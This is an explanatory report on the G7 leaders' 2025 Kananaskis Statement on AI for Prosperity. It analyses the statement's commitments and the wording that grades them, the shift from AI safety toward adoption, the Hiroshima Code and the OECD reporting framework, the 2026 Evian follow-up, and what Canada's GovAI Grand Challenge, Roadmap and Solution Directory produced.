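# The G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity (Kananaskis, June 2025)

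## What did the G7 leaders agree on AI at Kananaskis?

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) released their Statement on AI for Prosperity on 17 June 2025, the last day of their summit in Kananaskis, Alberta. Canada held the G7 presidency that year, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired the meeting. The leaders promised to speed up the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in government and small businesses, deal with AI's demand for energy, and help developing countries get access to the technology.

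The United States endorsed the AI statement even though President Donald Trump missed the second day of talks. On the evening of 16 June, he told reporters, "I wish I could stay for tomorrow" (Trump, 2025, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Following a Family Photograph*), then flew back to Washington as the war between Israel and Iran escalated. *Trump-less G7 summit produces consensus on AI, quantum and critical minerals* (Smith and Snyder, 2025) reported that officials had negotiated many of the details before the summit and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stayed on after Trump left.

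G7 summits normally end with one long communiqué. Carney asked instead for short statements on single topics, because a dispute over Russia's war in Ukraine could have blocked a single text covering everything. The chair's summary from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six of them: critical minerals, AI, quantum technology, wildfires, transnational repression and migrant smuggling. A seventh, on Israel and Iran, had come out the night before. The AI statement was the longest. John Kirton, who founded the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, counts 47 commitments in it, out of 130 in the seven documents (Kirton (2025), in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit*). That figure is rough, because the itemised list in Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025) has 48 numbered lines, including the sentence "We will power AI now and into the future" and four lines about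 a single guidebook for small firms. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, also include the chair's summary and count 150 commitments for the whole summit, 68% fewer than the year before.

### Why the statement binds nobody in law

The G7 brings together Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* explains that the group works by consensus and without a treaty. The country chairing the group sets the year's priorities and hosts the meetings. The leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, prepare the topics beforehand.

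The AI statement is a political promise. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* describes G7 decisions as "not legally binding" but influential, since other countries and international organisations look to them. No court can enforce the statement, and a government that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. Non-binding texts are also quick to conclude. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, the United States said the president can enter into them without a vote in Congress, although carrying them out may still depend on laws that Congress has passed.

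### From the preamble to the annex

In the preamble to their statement, the G7 (2025) leaders call for "innovation and adoption of secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". They repeat promises from 2024 about small firms and decent work, and they endorse "Data Free Flow with Trust", the G7's phrase for letting data cross borders under safeguards. They also acknowledge that AI will put pressure on power grids, that it challenges business models and job security in the cultural industries, and that developing countries have told the G7 they fear exclusion.

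The first commitments concern the use of AI in government. Canada is launching the GovAI Grand Challenge, a competition for AI solutions to public-sector problems, and will host Rapid Solution Labs to work on barriers that keep governments from adopting AI. The members will also set up the G7 AI Network (GAIN), a group of government experts. GAIN is to advance the Grand Challenge, write a roadmap for scaling up successful projects, and build a catalogue of open-source tools for members to share. Ministers are to look into public investment, including in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

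The leaders launch an AI Adoption Roadmap for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, usually firms with fewer than 250 employees). The roadmap is the annex to the statement and is separate from GAIN's roadmap for the public sector. In it, the leaders promise to keep funding adoption programmes, publish a common blueprint, cooperate on exchanges of skilled people, and develop tools that build trust in AI. In the same group of commitments, they promise to carry out a 2024 G7 action plan on AI in the workplace and produce a voluntary compendium of best practices. They also want more girls, and more people from "communities left behind by globalization", to study science and technology.

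The leaders want AI to use less power and want power systems to make better use of it. They will support more efficient models and data centres, and they task ministers with producing a work plan on AI and energy.

The passage on developing countries is the vaguest of the four. The leaders will help "bridge gaps in AI infrastructure and capacity" and invest in locally led projects. They plan to do this by "aligning our efforts" through a list of named initiatives, including AI for Development, a Canadian programme that already had C$16 million in funding.

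The annex then goes over the SME promises again at greater length, in four parts:

- **Readiness.** Members intend to promote programmes that offer small firms computing power, mentoring, worked examples and training.
- **Blueprint.** Members intend to deliver a guidebook, in cooperation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does research for the G7.
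- **Talent exchanges.** Members plan to connect people with AI skills, students included, with businesses that want to adopt the technology.
- **Trust.** Members will publish a toolkit for organisations that deploy AI. They will also publicise the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work since 2023 on governing advanced AI.

The table sets out who has to do what.

| Promise | Who must act | What they are to produce | By when |
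|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Grand Challenge | Canada | A competition and a series of Rapid Solution Labs | No date |
| G7 AI Network (GAIN) | All members | The network, a roadmap for scaling up public-sector projects, a catalogue of shareable tools | No date |
| Public-sector investment | "Relevant Ministers" | Nothing specific; they are to "explore" investments | No date |
| SME adoption programmes | All members | Continued funding, including for access to computing power | No date |
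| AI Adoption Blueprint | All members, with the OECD | Policy recommendations and case studies | No date |
| Talent exchanges | All members | More exchanges focused on AI adoption | No date |
| Trust in AI | All members, with outside partners | A toolkit for deployers; publicity for the reporting framework | No date |
| Workers | All members | A voluntary compendium of best practices | No date |
| AI and energy | "Relevant Ministers" | A work plan | End of 2025 |
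| Developing-country partners | All members; "interested" ones for the donors' group | Closer alignment of named initiatives | No date |

The energy work plan, which ministers were to deliver by the end of 2025, is the only promise with a deadline.

### How the verbs grade the promises

The leaders' verbs vary in strength. "We launch" commits them to little further action, because the announcement itself completes the launch. The Adoption Roadmap, for example, existed as soon as the annex was public. "We commit to" and "we will" are the firmest wording in the text.

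The leaders delegate work to ministers with the phrase "we task relevant Ministers", and the verb that follows determines how much the ministers must do. They have to deliver a plan on energy but need only "explore" public-sector investment, so they could consider that idea, reject it, and still have done everything the leaders asked.

"We intend to", "we plan to" and "we expect to" are weaker still. The weakest wording is about the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, a group of donors that "interested G7 members plan to strengthen". The leaders don't say which members are interested, so any of them can stay out without breaking a promise.

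Most of the soft verbs are in the annex, and they resemble those the US State Department recommends for texts with no legal force. Its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and suggests "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. It generally recommends against "will" too, because the word can cause confusion. The resemblance doesn't show that Americans drafted the annex. "We will" appears throughout the body of the statement and also in the annex, and the treaty-law handbook that the United States cites in its submission gives "will" as the usual word in non-binding texts.

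The Toronto political scientists who score summit promises use a different standard, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which lists "intend to" alongside "commit" and "will". By that standard, the annex's intentions are commitments. But the manual gives a lower rating to verbs that require no more of a government than it already does, such as "sustain". The pledge to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" therefore rates as weak, even though it follows a firm "we commit to".

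The strength of a commitment's verb may affect whether governments act on it. The manual compares 20 priority commitments from Kananaskis, on all subjects. By late December 2025 members' compliance, meaning how far they had acted on a promise, averaged 78% for the 12 with strong verbs and 35% for the eight with weak ones. But the researchers had halved the weak group's score as a penalty for low ambition. Without the penalty it would be about 70%, a gap of eight points on a very small sample. An earlier study by Kirton and Jessica Rapson, summarised in the manual, provides better evidence. It coded the verbs in more than 200 commitments by the G20, a larger group of major economies, and found that verb strength predicted compliance better than any other factor tested.

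The wording on the AI Adoption Blueprint shows how the strength of the leaders' commitments varies. In the body of the statement, they "commit to" publish "a common blueprint for AI adoption by SMEs". The annex also places "we commit to" above all four of its parts, but the sentence describing the document begins "We intend to deliver an AI Adoption Blueprint". The Blueprint will contain recommendations that governments "can choose to implement" and case studies that businesses "can choose to replicate". The members are therefore committed only to publishing it. A government could help write the Blueprint, endorse it and ignore every recommendation without breaking that commitment.

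### What the leaders left out

The statement includes no funding figures. In a press release at the close of the summit, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) announced up to C$185.6 million for AI. BetaKit's *G7 leaders conclude summit with commitments on AI and quantum* presented that sum as financial backing for the joint commitment, but the money was Canada's alone and most of it was for domestic use. The press release allocates C$174 million over three years to AI adoption by Canadian SMEs, up to C$10 million to a call for proposals on AI and energy, and C$145,000 to the International Energy Agency's work on the subject. Developing countries get C$1.5 million over four years, less than 1% of the total.

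The leaders also set no binding rules and placed no duties on the companies that develop AI. The annex describes developers as partners in a discussion about the opportunities and challenges of deploying AI. Members promise to publicise a reporting framework, which is a questionnaire about a voluntary code of conduct, but the leaders don't ask any company to fill it in. They also set no date for reviewing their own progress, so outsiders such as the Toronto group are left to check it.

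### How the press described it

The statement was mainly about adoption, and reporters that week mostly described it that way. A Canadian Press story carried by the radio station CJME opened with the pledge to increase the use of AI in the public sector and in smaller businesses, then covered energy and developing countries. In the American trade press, Nextgov's *G7 nations commit to advancing AI and quantum* (2025) described commitments that "hinge on innovation and leadership through collaboration". Schofield's *G7 summit issues statements on AI, quantum technology, critical minerals* (2025), in the legal press, led with the least firm part, the policy recommendations that governments "could implement" for SMEs.

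Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025) called the statement the most detailed on AI from G7 leaders to date. Kirton's counts of 24 AI commitments at the 2018 summit and 25 in 2024 are consistent with that description, though longer statements tend to produce higher counts. The Global News report also noted that the leaders promised to prepare workers for "AI-driven transitions" without saying how they would prevent the large-scale job losses that some AI developers had warned about.

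Much of the general coverage focused on other subjects. Gillies, Lawless and Weissert (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *G7 leaders discuss Ukraine after Trump’s early exit*, that the six remaining leaders "failed to reach major agreements" on Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and many other top issues. AI was one of the subjects on which all seven leaders agreed to a statement.

In *Canada wants to be the world's government AI lab*, published by the Canadian business outlet The Logic, Hemmadi (2025) wrote that the statement was "far lighter on regulatory talk" than earlier G7 texts and produced no major new initiative on governance. Hemmadi contrasted it with the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched two years before, and attributed the change to a wider shift among G7 governments. The article also quoted Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, who had said a week earlier that the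 country must stop "over-indexing" on AI's risks.

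## How does the statement fit the Hiroshima AI Process, and did it turn away from safety?

G7 leaders made their first commitments on AI in 2018, at another Canadian summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, during Donald Trump's first term. They promised to promote industry research into safety, protect personal data, and give guidance on human intervention in AI decisions. Kirton finds only two AI commitments in the next four summits.

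The G7 leaders returned to AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text and images, and to hold discussions before the end of the year. This became the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a longer, voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The leaders endorsed the results that December.

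### What the Code asks of developers

The Code is mostly about managing risk. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), developers should test their models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves, invest in cybersecurity and safety research, and respect intellectual property. The G7 Research Group adds that they should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, help terrorists or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights, but the group calls the framework's binding language "relatively weak". Kraus cites Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House, who said that the Code's drafters built heavily on promises AI companies had made to that administration.

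At first nobody monitored whether companies followed the Code. Italy made monitoring a priority of its 2024 G7 presidency, and the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to track voluntary use, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched its Reporting Framework in February 2025. The topics it asks companies about include risk identification, information security, content authentication and safety research, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD publishes the companies' answers in full but doesn't review or verify them.

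The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, two months before Kananaskis, and had published 25 by the end of the year. In May 2026 it launched version 2.0, which covers AI agents and has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy AI. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. By the end of November, 35 reports were online.

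Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds, but nine of the first 25 organisations had not yet filed a new report, including Amazon, which had pledged to. The French developer Mistral AI had also pledged to report but had not yet done so. Ten of the 35 reports, including one from the Paris transport operator RATP, came from France, which held the 2026 presidency and had no organisation in the first round. Among the 19 newcomers, Canada's Cohere is the only well-known developer of large language models. The framework is therefore growing mainly among companies that use AI or build products on it, while the Code's most demanding passages concern the few that train the most capable models.

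### A new job for the Hiroshima process

At Kananaskis the G7 leaders kept the Hiroshima process but gave it a commercial purpose. They placed it in the last part of the annex, under the heading "Unlock AI opportunity through trust-building". They wrote that small firms need trust "to provide assurance to customers", and said they would turn the shared principles into "concrete tools for SMEs". This plan includes the toolkit for deployers and the publicity for the Reporting Framework. The leaders also listed the process's Friends Group, a group of countries that support its aims, among the initiatives meant to help developing countries.

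This is a change of audience. The Code is for companies that build advanced AI, and it concerns what their models might do. The leaders at Kananaskis were thinking of a small business that buys an AI product and has to convince customers that it is reliable. Such a business can't test a model for biological threats, but it can choose a supplier that publishes a good report, which may give developers some reason to be careful.

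The OECD's language changed in the same way. When the OECD launched the framework in February 2025, secretary-general Mathias Cormann said companies could "demonstrate their focus on safety, accountability, and transparency" (ITEdgeNews, *OECD launches global framework*). For version 2.0, deputy secretary-general Yasushi Masaki used nearly the same sentence, with "security" in place of "safety", and said reporting would contribute to "the adoption of AI across industries" (IT-Online).

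### One word out, one word in

In 2024 the G7 leaders wanted workers to have the skills for "human-centric, safe, secure and trustworthy AI". At Kananaskis they called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". POLITICO's *G7 skirts touchy AI safety discussion* (2025) quoted a draft with the new phrase. It reported that the leaders had avoided overly strong language on AI safety and called this "a break with the past".

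The rest of the text supports that reading. Kraus points out that the word "safety" does not appear in it. "Safe" appears once, in the title of the 2024 action plan on AI in the workplace. "Risks" also appears once, where the leaders acknowledge developing countries' fear of "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", which is the risk of getting too little AI.

The leaders did mention harms under other names. They used "negative externalities", the economist's term for harms that fall on outsiders, four times. Two of those uses are about energy, and the other two are in a sentence that appears in both the preamble and the annex and doesn't specify the harms. The leaders also promised to respect human rights and privacy when governments use AI. But as Kraus notes, they left out the kind of harm that the Code was written for, such as AI-powered biological threats.

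How much one adjective matters is less clear. In AI policy, "secure" usually refers to protection against attackers, while "safe" also covers harm that a system causes without an attacker, so the swap narrows the meaning. Ministers kept using the new phrase, in the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) that December and in their declaration of May 2026, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness*. Yet the British government's page for the G7 (2026) declaration lists "AI safety" first among its topics. Officials evidently kept working on safety under a heading that avoided the word.

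### What the commitment counts can bear

Kirton counts 21 of the 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix (88%) as dealing with risks, compared with eight of the 47 at Kananaskis (17%). Kirton, who generally admires both summits, concludes that the leaders "deliberately shifted" from AI's risks to its rewards.

The drop is large, but the two figures are hard to compare because Kirton marks the eight risk commitments from Kananaskis one by one and gives only a total for Charlevoix. At least six of the Charlevoix commitments name no danger. They include promises to promote the use of AI by small companies and to encourage investment that helps unpaid caregivers, and three to involve women, underrepresented groups and marginalised people in developing AI. Since only three of the 24 fall outside the risk total, Kirton must have counted several of these as being about risk. Kirton did not count the similar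 Kananaskis promise to encourage girls to study science.

The Kananaskis figure also has problems. Its denominator includes lines as empty as "We will power AI now and into the future", and almost half of the total comes from the annex. Two of the eight statements counted as risk commitments are the same sentence, which appears in both the preamble and the annex. Another promises tools for SMEs that will unlock "market opportunities".

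A cruder test is to search Kirton's lists for the words themselves. The last two columns of the table show the results, using the 23 Charlevoix commitments that Kirton itemises.

| Summit | AI commitments | On risks, as Kirton counts them | Containing "safe" or "safety" | Containing "risk" in connection with AI's effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | No figure | 0 | 0 |
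| Apulia 2024 | 25 | No figure | 2 | 5 |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 47 | 8 | 1 (a title) | 0 |

These numbers are very small, and a word search misses anything phrased differently. At Hiroshima, for instance, the leaders spoke of "challenges", and the detail on risk came later, in the Code. Still, the table suggests that the Kananaskis statement breaks most sharply with 2024, when leaders promised to "manage the risks" of AI and take "a risk-based approach". The contrast with 2018 depends much more on who codes the texts. Kraus reads the G7's early texts, including Charlevoix, as generally focused on benefits, and describes a shift since then from enthusiasm to caution and back. Kirton treats the same Charlevoix text as the high point of concern about risk.

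### The missing promise on AI institutes

The clearest loss is the leaders' commitment, made at their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, to "deepening coordination between our respective institutes and offices focused on AI". These are government bodies that test advanced models, and most were then called AI safety institutes. The coordination was meant to build a shared understanding of risk management and advance international standards. The Kananaskis statement contains no equivalent commitment, and the G7 AI Network deals with governments' own use of AI.

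By then two of the main institutes had new names, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Kraus accepts that the new names may be mostly branding, but notes that the British institute also said it would stop working on bias, and that the American one took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

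Cooperation continued at a lower level. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reported that Britain and Canada agreed a partnership between their institutes around the time of the summit. In October 2025 the G7 CEG (2025), a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and regulators, encouraged governments to deal with the cybersecurity risks of AI. G7 officials therefore kept discussing risk after Kananaskis, although their leaders had stopped asking them to coordinate on testing.

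Shamir and Khullar, analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, thought this was a waste. G7 countries control much of the supply chain for AI and already cooperate on security. They suggested joint research on evaluating models, coordinated company disclosures that build on the Code, and shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. They argued that a country could do any of these without losing its competitive advantage.

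### How much of this was new?

G7 leaders had already promised to promote AI adoption in small and medium-sized companies in 2018 and 2024. In 2024 they also commissioned the workplace plan that the Kananaskis statement cites. Adoption had been one item among many in those earlier commitments, but at Kananaskis the leaders devoted a whole statement to it.

The leaders also didn't withdraw or weaken the Code, and they promised to publicise the Reporting Framework, which still includes questions on risk identification and safety research. A company that reported in April 2025 had the same voluntary commitments in July. It is fair to say that the leaders turned away from safety in what they chose to talk about and what new work they ordered, but they didn't dismantle the G7's existing safety work, most of which had never been binding.

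Kraus gives two arguments for the new emphasis. Faster adoption could spread benefits in health care and science, and rules written too early may not suit later systems. For example, a requirement to test a model once before release would make little sense if future models keep improving while in use. But Kraus finds the counterargument stronger, and events in 2026 went on to support it. Cooperation takes time, AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments that wait for a crisis may have to build both institutions and trust in a hurry.

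### Why the leaders changed the subject

Kraus's first explanation is American policy. Trump's second administration regarded much AI regulation as a threat to American companies, and some Republicans saw "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a month after Kananaskis, criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". Other leaders were already facing tariffs and talk of annexing Canada, so they had reason to avoid another quarrel.

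G7 members had already disagreed over AI at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there. Kirton writes that the European Union, the African Union and 62 countries accepted the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain rejected it. Because the G7 works by consensus, either country could have blocked a text at Kananaskis, but all seven members could endorse a statement about prosperity.

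Trump's politics can't be the whole explanation, because in 2018 he accepted the Charlevoix text, which referred to safety and misuse. Some of the Europeans had also changed their minds before he returned. Kraus recalls that in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models, 18 months after France had proposed covering them. In between, Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, was warning that the EU's AI Act could kill the company. Kraus also points to industry lobbying, rivalry with China and AI's growing commercial success. Shamir and Khullar likewise think that rapid progress led governments to compete to get the most value from the technology.

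Canada, which set the agenda, also had its own motives. Its Prime Minister described the aim of the whole summit as "building stronger economies", partly by speeding up the digital transition, and its AI minister had already complained that risk was getting too much attention.

Neither Kraus nor Shamir and Khullar quote a negotiator, so the explanations here are inferences from timing and from what governments said elsewhere. Canada's economic aims are enough to explain the statement's focus on adoption. They don't explain the disappearance of "safe" as well, since a government can promote adoption of safe AI, as the G7 did in 2024. American objections are the likelier reason for that omission, though Washington accepted the references to the Hiroshima process.

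### Evian: risk returns by way of finance

A year later, the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, after two shocks. The first was Anthropic's Mythos model, which, according to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), showed how vulnerable their countries' computer systems were. The second came days before the summit, when the Trump administration, citing national security, barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company had to suspend them for everyone.

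On the last day, 17 June 2026, the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that smaller developers also came, including Cohere, Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI. The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", so the word "safe" had returned to the agenda. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set standards for testing models, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced nothing binding. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners"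 scheme, which concerned supply as much as safety, to give other countries access to American models.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), a long text on the world economy, has one paragraph on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Citing its "rapid advancement", the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and risks with regulators, banks and technology companies. The ministers are to consider the financial sector, productivity and labour markets. The leaders also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another.

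This goes further than Kananaskis in one respect: the leaders now named frontier models as a possible source of danger and assigned someone to investigate. But the paragraph concerns finance, work and cybersecurity. In it the leaders didn't mention biological weapons, loss of human control or the Hiroshima process, and they didn't ask developers to do anything. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) also quotes an agreement at Evian on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, but doesn't name the document it comes from. If that agreement covers frontier models, it is closer to the 2024 promise on institutes than anything from Kananaskis is.

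G7 digital ministers returned to the wider risks at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. France, which chaired it, issued a chair's statement on frontier AI. The statement covers unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The ministers discussed what developers could do before and after releasing a model. They considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work but did not decide to create one. They also saw a use for the Hiroshima Reporting Framework and the international network of AI institutes, so both were again part of a discussion of dangerous models. However, a chair's statement is weaker than a text that all the leaders adopt, and the ministers envisaged only voluntary cooperation with developers.

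## What did the GovAI Grand Challenge and the other public-sector promises produce?

Canada could keep most of the promises about AI in government without waiting for the other members because it had offered to run the main project itself. By the end of March 2026, it had held the Grand Challenge and published the two products the leaders wanted from the G7 AI Network (GAIN). The leaders also asked ministers to explore public investment in AI, but that request has produced no visible result.

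### A two-week contest

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees the running of the federal government, organised the Challenge with Impact Canada, a unit of the Privy Council Office. The Government of Canada's *G7 GovAI Grand Challenge* allowed students, researchers, public servants, companies and civil-society groups from G7 and EU countries to enter, alone or in teams. Canadian federal employees could enter but not receive money. Japan set tighter terms for its applicants. The Digital Agency's *We posted the outline of the hackathon* (2025) specifies teams of four, with at least one engineer and one English speaker.

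Shafqat Ali, the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, opened the contest on 17 November 2025. The government planned to give ten entrants up to C$10,000 each, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Launch of the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge* (2025).

The Rapid Solution Labs ran online for a fortnight. The organisers revealed four problems on the opening day, and contestants had until 1 December to submit a solution. Government experts explained the problems at a panel on 19 November, and a question session followed on 25 November. Members of GAIN also coached the contestants, according to *G7 Canada* (2025) by Italy's Department for Digital Transformation.

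One of the four problems was how to improve government communication with people of varied needs and abilities. Another, Problem Statement 3, was about predicting future needs and allocating resources. The government's news releases don't spell out the problems, but the winning entries suggest that they also included routine paperwork and expert analysis.

Most of what is public about the judging comes from The Closure Letter's *Submission to the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge* (2026), a self-published account by a rejected entrant who then sought government records under Canada's access-to-information rules. By this account, prescreeners sorted the entries before expert panels judged them, and there were separate streams for entrants aged 13 to 17 and 18 to 29. Canada had told contestants to expect finalists by January 2026, but the Canadian judges finished around 10 February, after one had withdrawn.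 The author also complains that the released records contain no conflict-of-interest declarations from named officials, but their absence from those records doesn't show that anyone had a conflict.

Ali announced the results at a showcase on 16 March 2026. The contest drew more than 100 entries, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding* (2026) lists seven winning proposals, three fewer than planned. The awards totalled at most C$70,000, which was small compared with the prize in a 2026 British contest open only to civil servants. The winner of that contest received £50,000 of technical support, as Horton (2026) reported in *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*. The British contest drew 252 ideas, but an idea from an official takes less work than a prototype, so the entry counts are a poor measure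 of interest in the G7 contest.

### What the winners built

ReadyForm AI, by Akemi Izuko, Steven Tang and Oliver Chen, matches the first proposal on the Canadian list, an accessible interface for government forms. The University of Alberta's *UAlberta Computing Science Students Win G7 GovAI Challenge* (2026) describes a browser extension that intercepts a government PDF when a visually impaired person opens it and displays it in high contrast. A voice assistant guides the person through the form and scrolls to each field. The person answers aloud in any official language of a G7 country, and the software translates the answer and formats it for the form. The speech models can run on a government's own servers, so personal details need not go to an outside company.

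The American company Permion also won an award, according to *AI Grand Challenge Awards* (Sowa, 2026), a post by a member of the firm. Other subjects on the list include administrative work in hospitals, infrastructure upkeep, financial misinformation on social media, and bias in government communications. One project analyses public debate across online platforms so that policymakers can see what citizens think.

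A federal grant record, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *G7 AI Rapid Solutions Labs* (2026), lists C$10,000 for an individual in Battle, England. A second record with the same title lists the same amount for an individual in Munich. Both agreements ran from 24 to 31 March 2026. Canada's financial year ends on 31 March, so the dates probably reflect bookkeeping more than actual working time. But the money was meant for "further development", and neither record provides for development after that week or for a trial in a government office.

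Canada had said that a G7 country might eventually deploy a winning proposal, but none appears to have done so by late 2026. That outcome was likely because the prize was a grant rather than a contract. According to The Closure Letter, Canada's procurement ombudsman classed the Challenge as a funding programme, so no department had undertaken to buy anything.

The contest also differed from the leaders' stated aim, which was for the labs to tackle "the barriers we face in adopting AI in the public sector". Contestants received public-service problems and built AI tools for them. GAIN's roadmap covers the barriers themselves, such as contracts, data and unclear responsibility.

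### From one department to several

In their December 2025 declaration from Montréal, the G7 (2025) industry, digital and technology ministers reported that GAIN, which Canada chairs, was working on its catalogue and roadmap, and that members were "initiating discussions on measuring the impact of AI". The leaders' statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, had called for GAIN to ensure "measurable and real benefits" for communities. The catalogue and roadmap came out without any measurements of these benefits.

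The Government of Canada's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector*, dated 31 March 2026, is a checklist for officials who want to reuse a system that works elsewhere. It divides a project into five stages and lists tasks for each stage under four "pillars": design and engagement, governance and responsible AI, capacity-building, and measurement and continuous improvement.

Suppose a passport office has a form-filling assistant like ReadyForm AI, and the tax agency and the pensions department want it too.

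1. **Problem and planning.** Officials first find out whether people struggle with tax and pension forms for the same reasons, and whether a tool without AI would do. Under governance, they work out who controls the data, who pays, and whether the passport office's contract covers other departments or they must tender again. Under capacity-building, they check that their servers can cope. Under measurement, they record how the process performs now, for example how many forms come back with mistakes.
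2. **Piloting and observation.** Each department trains a small group of users, tries the assistant and changes it in response to their comments. The departments complete the required privacy, security and algorithmic impact assessments. The last of these examines how an automated system could affect people. Where possible they do this once for all three departments. They also set a standard, such as a maximum error rate, that the assistant must meet before full deployment.
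3. **Adoption and enablement.** The departments train everyone who will use the assistant, explain how jobs will change and tell staff where to report trouble. They prepare specialists to deal with failures, then compare the results with the earlier figures.
4. **Monitoring and optimisation.** Officials check whether the assistant serves different groups equally well, including, say, people with strong accents. They fix what falls short and keep track of costs and security. They may also consider making use of the tool compulsory.
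5. **Decommissioning or renewal.** If the tax agency has since replaced its PDFs with a simple website, it may no longer need the assistant. Officials decide whether to renew, replace or retire it, look at how dependent they have become on the supplier, and archive or dispose of the data.

This advice is sensible, and the early questions about contracts and budgets address obstacles that a clever prototype can't remove. But the Roadmap contains no worked example, cost estimate or deadline, and it notes that "not all actions are required for each project". It mostly covers moving a system between organisations and mentions other jurisdictions only briefly, naming federal, regional and municipal levels of government. An official who wanted to bring a Canadian tool to Italy would find little about whether Italy could accept Canada's assessments, a question that a G7 network is well placed to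 settle.

### A directory of directories

GAIN's other planned product was a catalogue of "open-source and shareable AI solutions". Hemmadi reported in June 2025 that the new network would share open-source code between members. The Government of Canada's *G7 AI Solution Directory*, also dated 31 March 2026, is a list of links to catalogues that governments and the EU keep or plan to keep, and contains no code itself.

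| Where | What the Directory lists |
|---|---|
| Canada | An early version of a register of AI systems that the federal government uses or has used |
| European Union | Public Sector Tech Watch, a European Commission observatory of new technology in government |
| European Union | AI on Demand, a platform to which users upload information on tools, data sets and services |
| France | A catalogue of widely applicable public-sector tools, still in development |
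| Germany | A catalogue of AI systems at federal, state and local level, which public employees can edit |
| United Kingdom | A showcase of public-sector projects already in use |

Italy, Japan and the United States have no national entry. For each catalogue, the Directory gives the country, title, description, language, link and intended audience. It has no field for the software licence or the location of the code. A Canadian official who spots a promising German system must therefore read the entry in German, find out who owns the software and ask whether Canada may use it.

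Canada nevertheless states that the Directory "fulfills the commitment" in the leaders' statement. That is generous, because a register of systems in use differs from a catalogue of systems that others can take and run. Still, the links can save officials some searching, and some of the catalogues may lead to reusable software. The Directory is due to grow as more members set up their own catalogues.

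### The investments nobody reported on

In Montréal the G7 ministers described the network, the labs, the catalogue and the roadmap, but didn't mention the investments in large language models and digital infrastructure that the leaders had asked them to explore. The Government of Canada's *G7 AI Challenge* (2026), a web page that gathers the public-sector commitments from Kananaskis, links to the Challenge, the Directory and the Roadmap, but to nothing on investment. Ministers may have discussed the investments privately and taken them no further.

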